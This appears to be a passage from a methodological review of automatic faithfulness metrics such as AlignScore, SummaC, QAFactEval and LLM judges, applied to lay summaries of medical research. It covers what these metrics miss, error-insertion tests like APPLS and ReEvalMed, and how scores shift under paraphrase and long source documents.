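Step 4 keeps only one chunk for each sentence, so AlignScore cannot combine evidence from two chunks. Take the summary sentence "The drug did not prevent strokes and caused more headaches". The results chunk supports the first half and the side-effects chunk supports the second, but neither supports the whole sentence, as the definition of alignment requires. The sentence might score 0.3 against each chunk, so a true sentence would count as mostly unsupported. If the writer split it into two sentences, they might score 0.90 and 0.96. Sentences that combine findings from across a trial are among the most useful in a lay summary, and they are the most likely to have this problem.

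How often this problem arises depends on the length of the source. The abstracts in FactPICO averaged about 344 tokens, so a typical one fits into a single chunk, while a full article of 7,000 tokens makes at least 20. The overlap between chunks helps when the evidence crosses a chunk boundary, but not when it is pages apart. Mujahid and colleagues use another method for long documents. For each summary sentence, it finds the most similar sentences in the source, adds their neighbours, scores each of these snippets and keeps the highest score. This method still scores one snippet at a time, and its search can miss the right passage.

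The model also processes each summary sentence without the ones before it, so in "It also helped them sleep" nothing shows what "it" and "them" refer to. Zha and colleagues warn that splitting up closely connected sentences may make the scores worse. The MiniCheck researchers tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to make sense alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but left AlignScore's average accuracy the same. The loss of context may therefore matter less in practice than in theory, although none of those datasets consisted of lay summaries.

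### Why omissions do not count

AlignScore checks each sentence of the summary against the source, but doesn't check whether the summary covers each sentence of the source. In ROUGE's terms, it measures precision, not recall. It therefore doesn't penalise omissions, and leaving out a doubtful sentence usually raises the score. "Researchers tested a drug in adults" would score close to 1 as a complete summary of the stroke trial, and so would a copy of the article's first paragraph.

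One trial that GPT-4 summarised for FactPICO compared general healthy-eating advice with several levels of personalised advice, one of which included a test for a gene linked to heart health. The summary said that learning whether they had the gene made no difference to how much of the vitamin folate people ate, but it left out the group that received general advice. The FactPICO researchers concluded that the omissions made the actual result impossible to understand. Checking each sentence of the summary against the abstract would not reveal the missing group.

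### SummaC, DAE and MiniCheck

SummaC is an older metric that pairs every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source and scores each pair with a model trained only on entailment data. Its zero-shot version, SummaC-ZS, averages the highest value for each summary sentence, as AlignScore does. Its convolution version, SummaC-Conv, counts how many of a summary sentence's values fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score, so a single unusually high value matters less. Because SummaC compares single sentences, it has trouble with evidence spread over two neighbouring source sentences. The two metrics also score the same texts at different levels. Chang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation*, scored plain versions of medical abstracts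 from three LLMs prompted without examples. The averages were 82, 76 and 71 out of 100 on AlignScore and 50, 38 and 37 on SummaC, with the models in the same order.

Dependency-arc entailment (DAE) checks units smaller than a sentence. A program breaks the summary into *dependency arcs*, grammatical links between two words, such as the link between "lower" and its subject "drug". In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) trained a model to estimate whether the source supports each arc. By their definition one unsupported arc makes a text non-factual, but they averaged the arc scores because using the lowest one proved very unstable. A later version, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), rejects a summary if any arc fails. DAE can point to the faulty words, which AlignScore cannot, but its original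 training data handled negation poorly. An arc was automatically labelled as supported if it appeared in the source sentence or a correct paraphrase. If a summary drops "not" from "The drug did not lower the risk of stroke", all its arcs are still in the source, so they are all labelled as supported even though the sentence is now false. In a sample that Goyal and Durrett checked by hand, most of the arcs wrongly labelled as supported were exact matches in the wrong context.

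MiniCheck is a small model that classifies each summary sentence as supported or unsupported by the source. To train it to combine evidence from several sentences, its developers built documents that require this. GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only when taken together. GPT-4 then worked all these sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a near-identical document that no longer supported the claim. Checking a summary against a trial report often requires combining sentences like this, such as when one identifies group A as the drug group and another gives the number of strokes in group A. But the examples averaged under 200 words, so they did not train the model to combine evidence that is pages apart. One version of MiniCheck is the AlignScore model with 14,000 of these examples added to its training.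 A larger version, which Mujahid and colleagues used, can take in 32,000 tokens at once, enough to process most articles without splitting them into chunks.

### Metrics that ask questions

QAFactEval (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses one model to pick noun phrases from the summary and write a question that each phrase answers. A second model answers the questions from the source, and a third rates how well those answers match the original phrases. Questions that the source cannot answer score 0, and the final score is the average over all questions. If the summary has "The Knicks beat the Bucks" but in the source they beat the Rockets, the answers to "Who did the Knicks beat?" don't match and the score is low. (*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), which introduces a metric for lay summaries, describes QAFactEval's questions as coming from the source, but they are generated from the summary.)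 The method works well for wrong names and numbers. It works less well for reversed findings, because a question such as "What lowered the risk of stroke?" can get the answer "the drug" from a source where the drug failed. The check for unanswerable questions should catch this, but it sometimes accepts unanswerable questions and rejects answerable ones. In one example from Fabbri and colleagues, it rejected a reasonable question about a band's concerts, so a correct summary scored 0.

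QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source. Its precision half works much like QAFactEval but compares answers by shared words. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" therefore score 0. "Wisdom teeth" and "third molars" would too, which is a serious problem for lay summaries. The recall half takes its questions from the source and estimates whether the summary answers them, so omissions lower the score. It does not check that the answer is right, so a summary with the wrong dose still gets credit for giving one. Another model weights the questions by importance, which it learned from the questions that editors' summaries of news stories tend to answer. The final score is the F1 of the two halves, so a faithful lay summary that leaves out most of the technical detail can still score badly.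 For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give a score of 0.45.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a summary, usually on a short scale and sometimes with reasons. What it checks depends on the prompt. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate simplicity, accuracy, completeness and brevity. The FactPICO researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 4 on each part of a trial: the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the intervention was compared with) and the outcome. A rating of 1 meant that the part was missing, so the ratings could capture omissions. In a two-stage version, GPT-4 first extracted these parts from the abstract and the summary and then rated them. Judges can also fail to follow their instructions. Alpaca, a small model, gave average ratings below the bottom of the scale, and Mistral often assessed the abstract instead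 of the summary. Those models date from 2023, and current ones follow instructions far better. Specialised metrics are still cheaper to run: in the MiniCheck tests, checking the same 13,000 examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.20 with AlignScore.

### When AlignScore runs against a reference

AlignScore can compare any two texts, and some researchers give it a reference summary in place of the source. Hoque, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Low-Rank Adapted Vision–Language Models for Radiology Image Captioning*, compared ten models that caption medical images. A text metric cannot process an image, so they ran AlignScore against the human-written caption and reported the result under "factuality". Here the score measures whether the reference supports the generated caption, so a correct finding that the reference omits lowers the score, as it does with ROUGE.

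The highest AlignScore among the ten models was 0.109, while the lay summaries in FactPICO averaged between 0.61 and 0.88 when scored against their abstracts. The reference captions averaged only about 21 words and could support very few statements, so the gap does not show how much less accurate the models' captions were.

The choice of source has a similar but milder effect. If a lay summary mentions how many patients dropped out, and only the full article gives that number, the sentence is supported when AlignScore checks it against the article but not against the abstract. An AlignScore for a lay summary means little unless the researchers report which source text they used.

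## Tests that insert known errors

One way to measure a metric's sensitivity to errors is to insert them into a summary through controlled edits, called *perturbations*. *APPLS* (Guo, August and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to ROUGE and BERTScore, and You and Guo applied it to AlignScore and other source-based metrics. Both studies used lay summaries of medical research. The closest thing to a test of all three metrics together uses radiology reports.

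### How APPLS makes its summaries

APPLS is a collection of medical summaries with deliberately inserted errors and other edits. Guo and colleagues tested 14 measures on it: eight established automatic scores, five surface features such as sentence length, and ratings by GPT-4.

Most of the texts come from CELLS, which pairs abstracts from 12 biomedical journals with lay summaries by the abstracts' authors or other experts. APPLS uses 6,311 of the about 63,000 pairs in CELLS. The abstracts average 283 words and the lay summaries 178. Guo and colleagues repeated the tests on PLABA, a set of 750 abstracts that experts rewrote in plainer language. The rewritten versions are about as long as the originals and share much of their wording, so Guo and colleagues treated PLABA only as a back-up.

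They did not edit the human-written lay summaries, because an edited copy of the reference would be unrealistically close to it. They made a new summary of each CELLS abstract instead:

1. A program tried every possible selection of sentences from the abstract and kept the one with the highest ROUGE-L against the human lay summary.
2. Translation software turned that selection into German and back into English, to vary the wording.

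The results average five sentences and 134 words. For PLABA, they simply translated the reference into German and back.

A CELLS candidate is therefore a lightly reworded set of sentences from the abstract, still in technical language, and few people would call it a lay summary. Picking the sentences that best match the reference also makes the test easier for ROUGE, because changing a word lowers the score only if that word matched one in the reference. A summary that explains the study in different words from the abstract usually has fewer matches, so more of its errors would leave the score unchanged.

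Translation itself added some errors. Two annotators with degrees in biology compared 100 translated passages with the originals, and in 34 of 199 ratings they disagreed that the translation had kept the facts. In one of Guo and colleagues' illustrations, a passage states that the coronavirus infected 59 million people and "killed more than one of them", while a simplified version of the same passage gives 1.39 million deaths. The unedited summaries therefore already contain some errors, and the test measures the effect of adding more.

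### The planted errors

The four kinds of edit that concern faithfulness are number changes, verb changes, medical term changes and negation. The verb changes have a harmful version and a supposedly harmless one. All the examples come from the coronavirus passage.

| Edit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number swap | Add between 1 and 5 to a number | 59 million people becomes 64 million |
| Entity swap | Replace a medical term with a related one | SARS-CoV-2 becomes canine adenovirus |
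| Antonym verb swap | Replace a verb with its opposite | "killed" becomes "saved" |
| Synonym verb swap | Replace a verb with a similar one | "killed" becomes "stamped out" |
| Negation | Negate a sentence, once at most | "has infected" becomes "hasn't infected" |

The entity swap is the most elaborate. It takes candidate replacements from the UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, and picks one that reads fluently and that an entailment model classifies as contradicting the original sentence.

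The number swap, which adds 5, is cruder. It makes a dose of 1 mg six times as large but hardly matters when applied to a trial's 1,300 patients. It also never produces an error like 5 mg becoming 50 mg. A metric can reasonably ignore the trivial changes, so an ideal score should react to this edit on average but not every time.

Guo and colleagues varied how much of each summary they changed, up to every number, verb or term that the rule could apply to. They plotted each metric's average score against the share changed. A good metric's score should fall steadily as errors accumulate.

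### How the scores responded

None of the eight automatic scores detected the number swaps, probably partly because lay summaries leave out most of an abstract's numbers, as Goldsack and colleagues found. If the reference never mentions the 59 million, ROUGE scores 59 and 64 the same, because neither matches a word in the reference.

BERTScore generally did well on the other faithfulness edits, except that it reacted somewhat to synonym swaps and not to antonym swaps. A synonym such as "stamped out" could therefore lower the score more than an antonym such as "saved". One would expect this from embeddings that place opposites close together. Guo and colleagues did not include ROUGE among the metrics that did well on faithfulness, and they describe all the established metrics as inconsistent.

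QAEval did best. Unlike QAFactEval, it is a reference-based metric. It generates questions from the reference summary and checks whether the generated summary answers them correctly. Synonym swaps changed its scores least, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for faithfulness, with a warning about its limits. This stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because metrics of this type mostly use questions about nouns, and a metric with few questions about verbs will miss harmful verb changes as well as harmless ones.

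The GPT-4 judge rated each summary from 0 to 100, and its ratings also fell as the errors increased. The ratings were more sensitive to entity swaps when the prompt listed all four qualities under study (informativeness, simplicity, coherence and faithfulness) than when it asked about one at a time. Asking for an explanation made little difference.

APPLS also includes a test roughly equivalent to the false addition. Guo and colleagues inserted sentences from unrelated Cochrane abstracts, such as a line about antipsychotic doses in the passage about the coronavirus. ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval all fell, but they also fell when the inserted text was a correct definition of a term in the summary. The scores therefore drop when the added text is missing from the reference, whether it is true or false.

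### How large a drop matters

A drop in a score matters only if it is large compared with the differences people use to choose between systems. To measure these differences, Guo and colleagues surveyed the 601 long papers at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the 109 that compared a new text-generation or summarisation system with an older one, the median gain was 0.89 points for ROUGE and 0.55 for BERTScore, on a scale of 0 to 100.

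The lengths of the APPLS texts limit how much one wrong word can lower ROUGE. With a summary of 134 words and a reference of 178, losing one match lowers ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by at most 2 / (134 + 178), or 0.64 points. ROUGE-2 can fall by up to 1.29 points, because a word belongs to two word pairs. APPLS reports the average of the three scores, which one wrong word can lower by at most 0.86 points. A system with a typical published gain could therefore get one number wrong in every summary and still score slightly higher than its predecessor.

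The BERTScore figure is rougher because the survey pooled scores from different underlying language models. Both figures also describe differences that researchers published, which readers may not notice.

### Conclusions from reversed evidence

Tests can insert errors by negating claims as well as by changing words. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave language models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and asked them to write each meta-analysis's conclusion. The researchers then negated the factual claims in the abstracts and repeated the task. The models followed the negated evidence and wrote fluent, false conclusions.

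Three LLM judges compared every conclusion with the published one and rated it from 0 to 5, and Ha and colleagues also computed BERTScore. These are the averages for four of the seven model versions:

| Model | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| o4-mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
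| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |

For five of the seven, the false conclusions had the higher BERTScore, but the gaps are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01, so they are better treated as ties. BERTScore was also about 0.84 when the models had only the title and no abstract. It evidently measured little beyond whether the conclusions were about the same topic.

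Like BERTScore, the judges compared each text with a reference. Such a comparison can therefore expose a reversed finding if the reference contains the finding and the comparison is good enough. A published conclusion nearly always contains the main finding, but a lay summary used as the reference may leave out the dose or the number of patients, and then no judge could check those details against it.

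These conclusions were for specialists, not lay readers. Ha and colleagues also compared the judges' ratings with those of people with medical backgrounds and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, but they did this only for conclusions that the models wrote without negated evidence. The judges' ratings fell so far that this limitation probably doesn't matter much. AlignScore's result would depend entirely on which abstracts it received. It would count the false conclusions as faithful if it checked them against the negated abstracts.

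### AlignScore on altered lay summaries

APPLS includes no metric that checks facts against the source, so it does not test AlignScore. You and Guo partly filled this gap with two sets of 200 abstracts and their human-written lay summaries. One is a random sample from CELLS. The other, PlainFact, contains some of the most readable CELLS summaries, mainly of Cochrane reviews, with expert labels for each sentence.

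They assumed that the original summaries were correct, because experts on the research had written them. To make wrong versions, they had GPT-4o alter every sentence. The prompt listed five kinds of change, modelled on APPLS: changing a number, a named thing such as a drug or virus, a verb, or another word, or negating the sentence. In the prompt's example, two methods of birth control become five.

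Each metric then scored 200 correct and 200 altered summaries from each set. The table gives the AUC-ROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance level. The last column comes from a second test, described below, in which a program altered the CELLS summaries using the APPLS entity swap.

| Metric | CELLS | PlainFact | CELLS, entity swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| QAFactEval | 93.5 | 96.4 | 89.4 |
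| AlignScore | 89.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 83.4 | 85.3 | 65.7 |
| SummaC | 67.6 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| QuestEval | 66.4 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| DAE | 55.0 | 51.7 | 56.8 |

AlignScore ranked a correct summary above an altered one about nine times out of ten. The pairs included summaries of different articles, which is a harder test than comparing each summary with its own altered copy. SummaC ranked the correct summary higher only two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, although it also matches each sentence to its best support. AlignScore's longer passages and broader training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate their effects. QAFactEval scored a little higher than AlignScore, but their 99% confidence intervals on CELLS overlap (90.2 to 96.3 and 85.3 to 93.3, respectively). You and Guo used AlignScore's smaller, default model, so the larger one might close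 the gap. Their own metric, PlainQAFact, scored about the same as QAFactEval.

These figures probably overstate how well AlignScore detects errors, mainly because every sentence in an altered summary had been changed. A real summary is more likely to have only one wrong sentence. PlainFact summaries average about 14 sentences, so changing one sentence would lower the score by only about a fourteenth as much.

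A smaller problem works in the opposite direction. The prompt allowed GPT-4o to replace a verb with a near-synonym, or a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Using a more general word often leaves a sentence true, since a dog is an animal. You and Guo still counted every altered summary as wrong, so a metric that correctly accepted such a sentence scored lower.

### When a program inserts the errors

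GPT-4o also wrote the errors that the GPT-4o judge had to find, so the judge's near-perfect score might partly come from detecting its own phrasing. You and Guo warn that the altered summaries may contain detectable artefacts that real errors lack, and they ran the entity-swap test to check for this.

With these errors, AlignScore dropped from 89.6 to 75.9, wrongly preferring the altered summary in about a quarter of pairs instead of a tenth. Llama 3.1 dropped by even more. GPT-4o stayed at 98.4, so artefacts in its own writing do not explain its lead.

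The drop is surprising because the swap chooses terms that an entailment model classifies as contradictory, and AlignScore's model does much the same job. One possible reason is medical vocabulary. A metric has to treat "heart attack" in a lay summary as equivalent to "myocardial infarction" in the abstract, and a model with little medical training may also treat a different heart condition as equivalent. Another possibility is that the program found no suitable term in some sentences and left them correct, which would raise a wrong summary's average score. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more, but it shows that AlignScore's result depends heavily on who or what inserts the errors.

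QAFactEval fell by only four points, even though this test suits it unusually well. It generates questions about noun phrases, which are what an entity swap replaces. You and Guo did not run a similar test for numbers or negations alone.

### The three metrics on the same reports

You and Guo did not score any summaries with ROUGE or BERTScore, and used BERTScore only inside PlainQAFact, to compare answers. Their figures can't be compared with those in APPLS, which measures how far a score falls, not how often a correct summary outscores an incorrect one.

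Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore and AlignScore on the same medical texts. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as the location or size of an abnormality. Experienced clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. Half had an error that could harm a patient, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 9 cm, and half had a harmless change, such as a tube's distance from a landmark changing from 1 cm to 0.9 cm.

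Each metric compared the rewritten report with the original. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the harmful errors, and lower is better. The first three rows average the results for errors of location, severity, description and change over time.

| Harmful error | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | 92.5 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Invented finding | 92.1 | 98.2 | 69.7 |
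| Omitted finding | 89.9 | 97.3 | 93.5 |
| Wrong size or distance | 95.8 | 99.1 | 77.6 |
| Wrong negation | 88.7 | 97.7 | 79.2 |
| All harmful errors | 87.9 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AlignScore fell much further than ROUGE-L and BERTScore for wrong details and invented findings. The 100-point scale somewhat exaggerates its advantage over BERTScore, which rarely uses the lower part of its range, but ROUGE-L does not have that limitation and still averaged above 92 for wrong details. For omissions, AlignScore fell less than either, hardly changing when a finding was missing, as its formula implies. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell slightly more for omissions than for wrong details. In this table, they were least sensitive to wrong numbers, in line with APPLS, and AlignScore also penalised wrong numbers less than most other wrong details.

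Li and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion, that AlignScore cannot reliably tell harmless changes from harmful ones. All three metrics gave lower averages to the harmless changes (66.0 for ROUGE-L, 93.0 for BERTScore and 63.1 for AlignScore) than to the harmful ones. But the comparison is uneven, because they kept most of the surrounding report for harmful errors and often only the changed phrase for harmless ones. They did this so that harmless pairs would not score highly merely because most of the text matched, but it also made the harmless change a much larger share of the text compared.

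The effect is clear in the size edits, where AlignScore averaged 77.6 for harmful changes of size or distance and 25.8 for harmless ones. A checker that treats 0.9 cm as a contradiction of 1 cm will give a low score to a phrase that contains little else, while a long report with an incorrect 9 cm mass will score higher because its other sentences are accurate. The test therefore doesn't settle whether AlignScore can separate serious errors from trivial ones, but it does show that the metric doesn't account for how much a difference matters to a patient.

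A smaller experiment in the same study has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues made five versions of each of four reports, ranging from changes of style to outright self-contradiction. Reports with one serious error scored higher on every metric than reports with minor, harmless inaccuracies, but the harmless versions had more words changed. With only four reports, the result is little more than an illustration. It is a fair one, though, because real systems also produce correct reports that differ from the reference by more words than incorrect ones do.

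Unlike lay summaries, the rewritten radiology reports kept the original's technical language, so the test did not show whether AlignScore can match a fact to its everyday wording. The comparison with ROUGE-L and BERTScore is useful for judging how the metrics respond to errors, but it provides little evidence of how they handle the rewording that makes lay summaries hard to score.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

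Errors inserted by adding 3 to a number or picking a term from a vocabulary differ from the errors that systems make. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* compared the errors of real news summarisers with the artificial errors used to train error detectors, and found a marked mismatch. In one set of very short news summaries, 60% of the errors made by the BART model brought in material from outside the article. Summarisers trained on another set of news stories made different mistakes, so artificial errors that imitated the mistakes in one set would have been a poor match for the other. Detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones.

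Those summarisers are old, and current language models make fewer and different errors. But a metric's score on any test that plants errors by rule still depends on the mixture of errors, and neither APPLS nor You and Guo's prompt bases its mixture on counts of errors in real lay summaries.

Subtler errors are also harder to find. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a test with inserted errors outside medicine, found that the language models of the time struggled with more than 30% of its cases. The researchers reviewed 60 of the wrong summaries by hand. Most had information that the document did not support, a wrong inference from its contents, or a slight shift in meaning. GPT-4o scored 99% on lay summaries with an error in every sentence, but it could do much worse on errors like these. The models that people would use as judges today are considerably stronger.

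Planted errors can also exaggerate the weakness of ROUGE and BERTScore, because a poor system usually makes other mistakes that lower its score. But a good system may produce exactly the kind of summary that the tests imitate, one that is fluent and close to the reference but contains a single error.

Devaraj and colleagues found some subtle errors in simplified Cochrane abstracts, such as reporting a lack of evidence where the source had found no difference. None of the faithfulness edits in APPLS would produce such an error.

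## Tests that change the wording and keep the facts

A faithfulness score should fall when a summary gets a fact wrong and stay the same when only the wording changes. Lay summaries reword almost everything, so for them the second requirement matters as much as the first.

Reference-based metrics do badly on this requirement in medicine. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase generated chest CT reports without changing the findings. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore scores fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the system that wrote the reports. But when they inserted several errors into correct reports, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02. Extra references don't fully solve the problem. In the plain-language rewriting contest described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025),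 the organisers wrote several good versions of each text, but word-matching scores still correlated poorly with human judgements of accuracy.

Word matching can produce a false research finding. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) examined whether AI diagnosis depends on how patients talk. A word-matching measure indicated that models lost clinical information when patients used less educated language, but the models had mostly written "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the measure required "retrosternal crushing pain".

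A metric can give stable scores when the wording changes and still judge reports poorly. The metric CRG compares only which abnormalities the reports mention. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, it was among the least affected by rephrasing, but its scores correlated negatively with clinicians' ratings.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, applied both requirements to source-based metrics. They used LLM-written summaries of fairly short texts. Each summary contained an error and came with a copy that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They then had a GPT-4 model make harmless edits, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping in synonyms or reordering sentences. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and barely change after the other edits.

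QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores hardly rose after the corrections. AlignScore responded to them, but Ramprasad and Wallace found that it was overly sensitive to harmless edits, as were SummaC and UniEval, a model that scores a summary by answering yes-or-no questions about it. MiniCheck often gave a sentence a lower score when it expressed the same fact with a "not". The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, was best at both responding to corrections and ignoring harmless edits.

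They also tried adding sentences with no factual content. When they appended "The summary entails the information the document discusses" to a one-sentence summary about the PlayStation 4, its AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The added sentence scored 0.93 alone, so averaging the sentence scores explains part of the rise. They chose a striking example, but on average such additions raised SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did.

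A different weakness of the LLM judge is that its own knowledge can override the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. It scored a true but unsupported statement above a supported false one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. This could matter for a trial that overturns accepted medical opinion, since a summary repeating the old opinion might score too high. The rate is low, though, and the judge was a small model from 2024.

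### Searching a long document for evidence

Full medical articles are much longer than these texts. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) introduced the snippet search that Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein later used for long documents. In the original version, a metric scores each summary sentence against three snippets from the article. Each snippet contains a sentence similar to the summary sentence, along with the sentences before and after it.

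This search takes less computation than checking every passage, and it covers the end of an article as well as the beginning. On long scientific articles, including medical ones from PubMed, the method agreed with expert ratings better than the other metrics tested. Part of that evidence is a little circular, because in one of the two collections the experts saw only two snippets for each summary sentence, chosen by the same kind of similarity search. If that search missed the decisive passage, the experts did not see it either. In the other collection, they judged each summary against the whole article.

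Mujahid and colleagues used this method to repeat Ramprasad and Wallace's harmless edits on long documents. They tested six metrics: AlignScore, the two versions of SummaC, MiniCheck, UniEval and BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary after reading the source. The summaries were all human-written and came from three collections:

- 260 summaries of science fiction stories, which averaged about 6,100 tokens
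- 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, which averaged about 10,800 tokens
- 100 long answers to questions about computer science, each drawing on several papers that together averaged about 14,700 tokens

GPT-4o made seven edited versions of each summary. The table shows how much the average score changed. Each cell gives the results for law, fiction and computer science, in that order.

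| Edit | AlignScore | SummaC-ZS | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 0.52 / 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.84 / 0.56 / 0.32 |
| Paraphrase | -0.14 / -0.02 / -0.01 | +0.01 / -0.01 / 0 | +0.01 / 0 / 0 |
| Simpler sentences | +0.04 / -0.02 / +0.01 | +0.09 / +0.01 / +0.04 | +0.01 / -0.01 / +0.03 |
| Synonyms | -0.04 / +0.02 / +0.01 | +0.01 / +0.01 / +0.01 | -0.01 / -0.01 / 0 |
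| Smaller vocabulary | -0.01 / -0.03 / +0.01 | 0 / -0.01 / +0.01 | +0.01 / -0.01 / +0.03 |
| More concise | -0.10 / -0.07 / -0.02 | -0.06 / -0.03 / +0.01 | 0 / -0.03 / 0 |
| Negation | -0.14 / +0.02 / -0.01 | -0.16 / -0.02 / -0.05 | -0.44 / -0.26 / -0.13 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | +0.06 / +0.04 / +0.05 | +0.10 / +0.06 / +0.05 | -0.06 / +0.01 / +0.07 |

Paraphrasing a legal summary lowered its AlignScore by 0.14, more than a quarter of the original score and about as much as a factual correction changed it in the short-document study. The same edit lowered SummaC-Conv, which the table omits, by 0.12, but hardly changed SummaC-ZS. MiniCheck was very steady except under negation. Rises and falls can also cancel out in an average. When Mujahid and colleagues ignored the direction of the changes, AlignScore changed the most of any metric on the legal texts.

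The most encouraging result for lay summaries is that simplifying sentences changed AlignScore by 0.04 at most. Making the text more concise was more of a problem, probably because each sentence then needs evidence from more than one passage.

The negation results are hard to interpret because many of the edits may have changed the meaning. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations that preserved it, such as changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive". But an entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with 5% or less for the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues reply that the check looks at one sentence at a time and may misjudge negations that make sense across the whole summary. But in the example they print, the original text says that data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited text says that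 they do not. If many edits reversed the meaning like this, MiniCheck's scores were right to drop sharply, and the worrying result is that AlignScore's barely changed on fiction and computer science.

### Short snippets and broad claims

AlignScore's original scores are low. Human-written summaries of fiction averaged 0.18 on a scale where 1 means full support, which leaves little room for a harmful edit to lower the score. The search method probably contributes to these low scores. Mujahid and colleagues tested AlignScore with someone else's search procedure, which uses three-sentence snippets of roughly 40 to 85 tokens in these collections, while AlignScore normally uses chunks of about 350 tokens. Its usual procedure might give steadier scores.

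Their experiment with snippet size fits this explanation. They scored the original summaries against single source sentences, then added one neighbouring sentence on each side, then two. AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64 on law and from 0.10 to 0.18 to 0.24 on fiction. SummaC-ZS, which compares single sentences whatever the snippet size, rose by only 0.03 on both. MiniCheck scored 0.53 on law with one neighbour on each side, but 0.84 in the main experiment, where it apparently had the whole document.

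Higher scores for good summaries don't show that longer snippets help a metric detect errors. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels of which sentences were wrong. A longer snippet is also more likely to contain text that seems to support a false sentence.

The same gap affects their finding about broad claims. They measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. High similarity suggests a general statement that draws on much of the document. Such sentences got lower scores on law and, less strongly, on fiction, with particularly sharp falls for AlignScore and BARTScore. On computer science, many metrics gave them higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same claim. The researchers interpreted the lower scores as a loss of reliability, which is reasonable if the human-written summaries are accurate.

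### From legal texts to medical articles

None of the three collections was medical, and Mujahid and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to medicine. But eLife and PLOS articles are similar in length to the legal and computer science documents. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, report averages of 14,046 tokens for eLife and 8,902 for PLOS. Anyone who scores a lay summary against a full article has to choose passages, and that choice can change AlignScore by more than most of the edits did.

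Broad claims are harder to predict. The central sentence of a lay summary often condenses a whole trial, just as the difficult legal sentences condense a judgment. But a medical article usually repeats its main finding in the abstract, results and discussion. This repetition may help, as it seems to have done in computer science, though it wouldn't help with findings that appear only once.

The edits were also milder than lay rewriting. GPT-4o simplified sentences, but it was not asked to replace "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" or to explain what a placebo is. The similarity search might also miss a passage if the summary has replaced its technical terms. The small changes in the table for simpler sentences therefore probably understate the changes for a real lay summary.

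A test on clinical trials partly fills this gap, though it used short passages, not whole summaries. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, asked competitors to build systems that decide whether a statement follows from part of a breast cancer trial report or contradicts it. This is close to what AlignScore does for each sentence. Some statements were reworded, for example with "2 weeks" in place of "14 days". They measured consistency, the share of cases where a system gave the same answer to the original and to an edited version with the same correct answer.

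The most consistent of the leading systems scored 0.81 for consistency, and one that used GPT-4 scored 0.78. Several built on DeBERTa, a model similar to the one inside AlignScore, scored between 0.73 and 0.76, meaning they changed their answers on about a quarter of the edits that should have made no difference. The GPT-4 system was much better at changing its answer when the meaning changed (0.95). However, nearly half of the harmless edits added a medical definition that wasn't in the trial report, so a strict entailment system would have had some reason to reject them. Current models are far stronger than the 2024 entries, so these figures are better evidence about small entailment models than about today's LLM judges.

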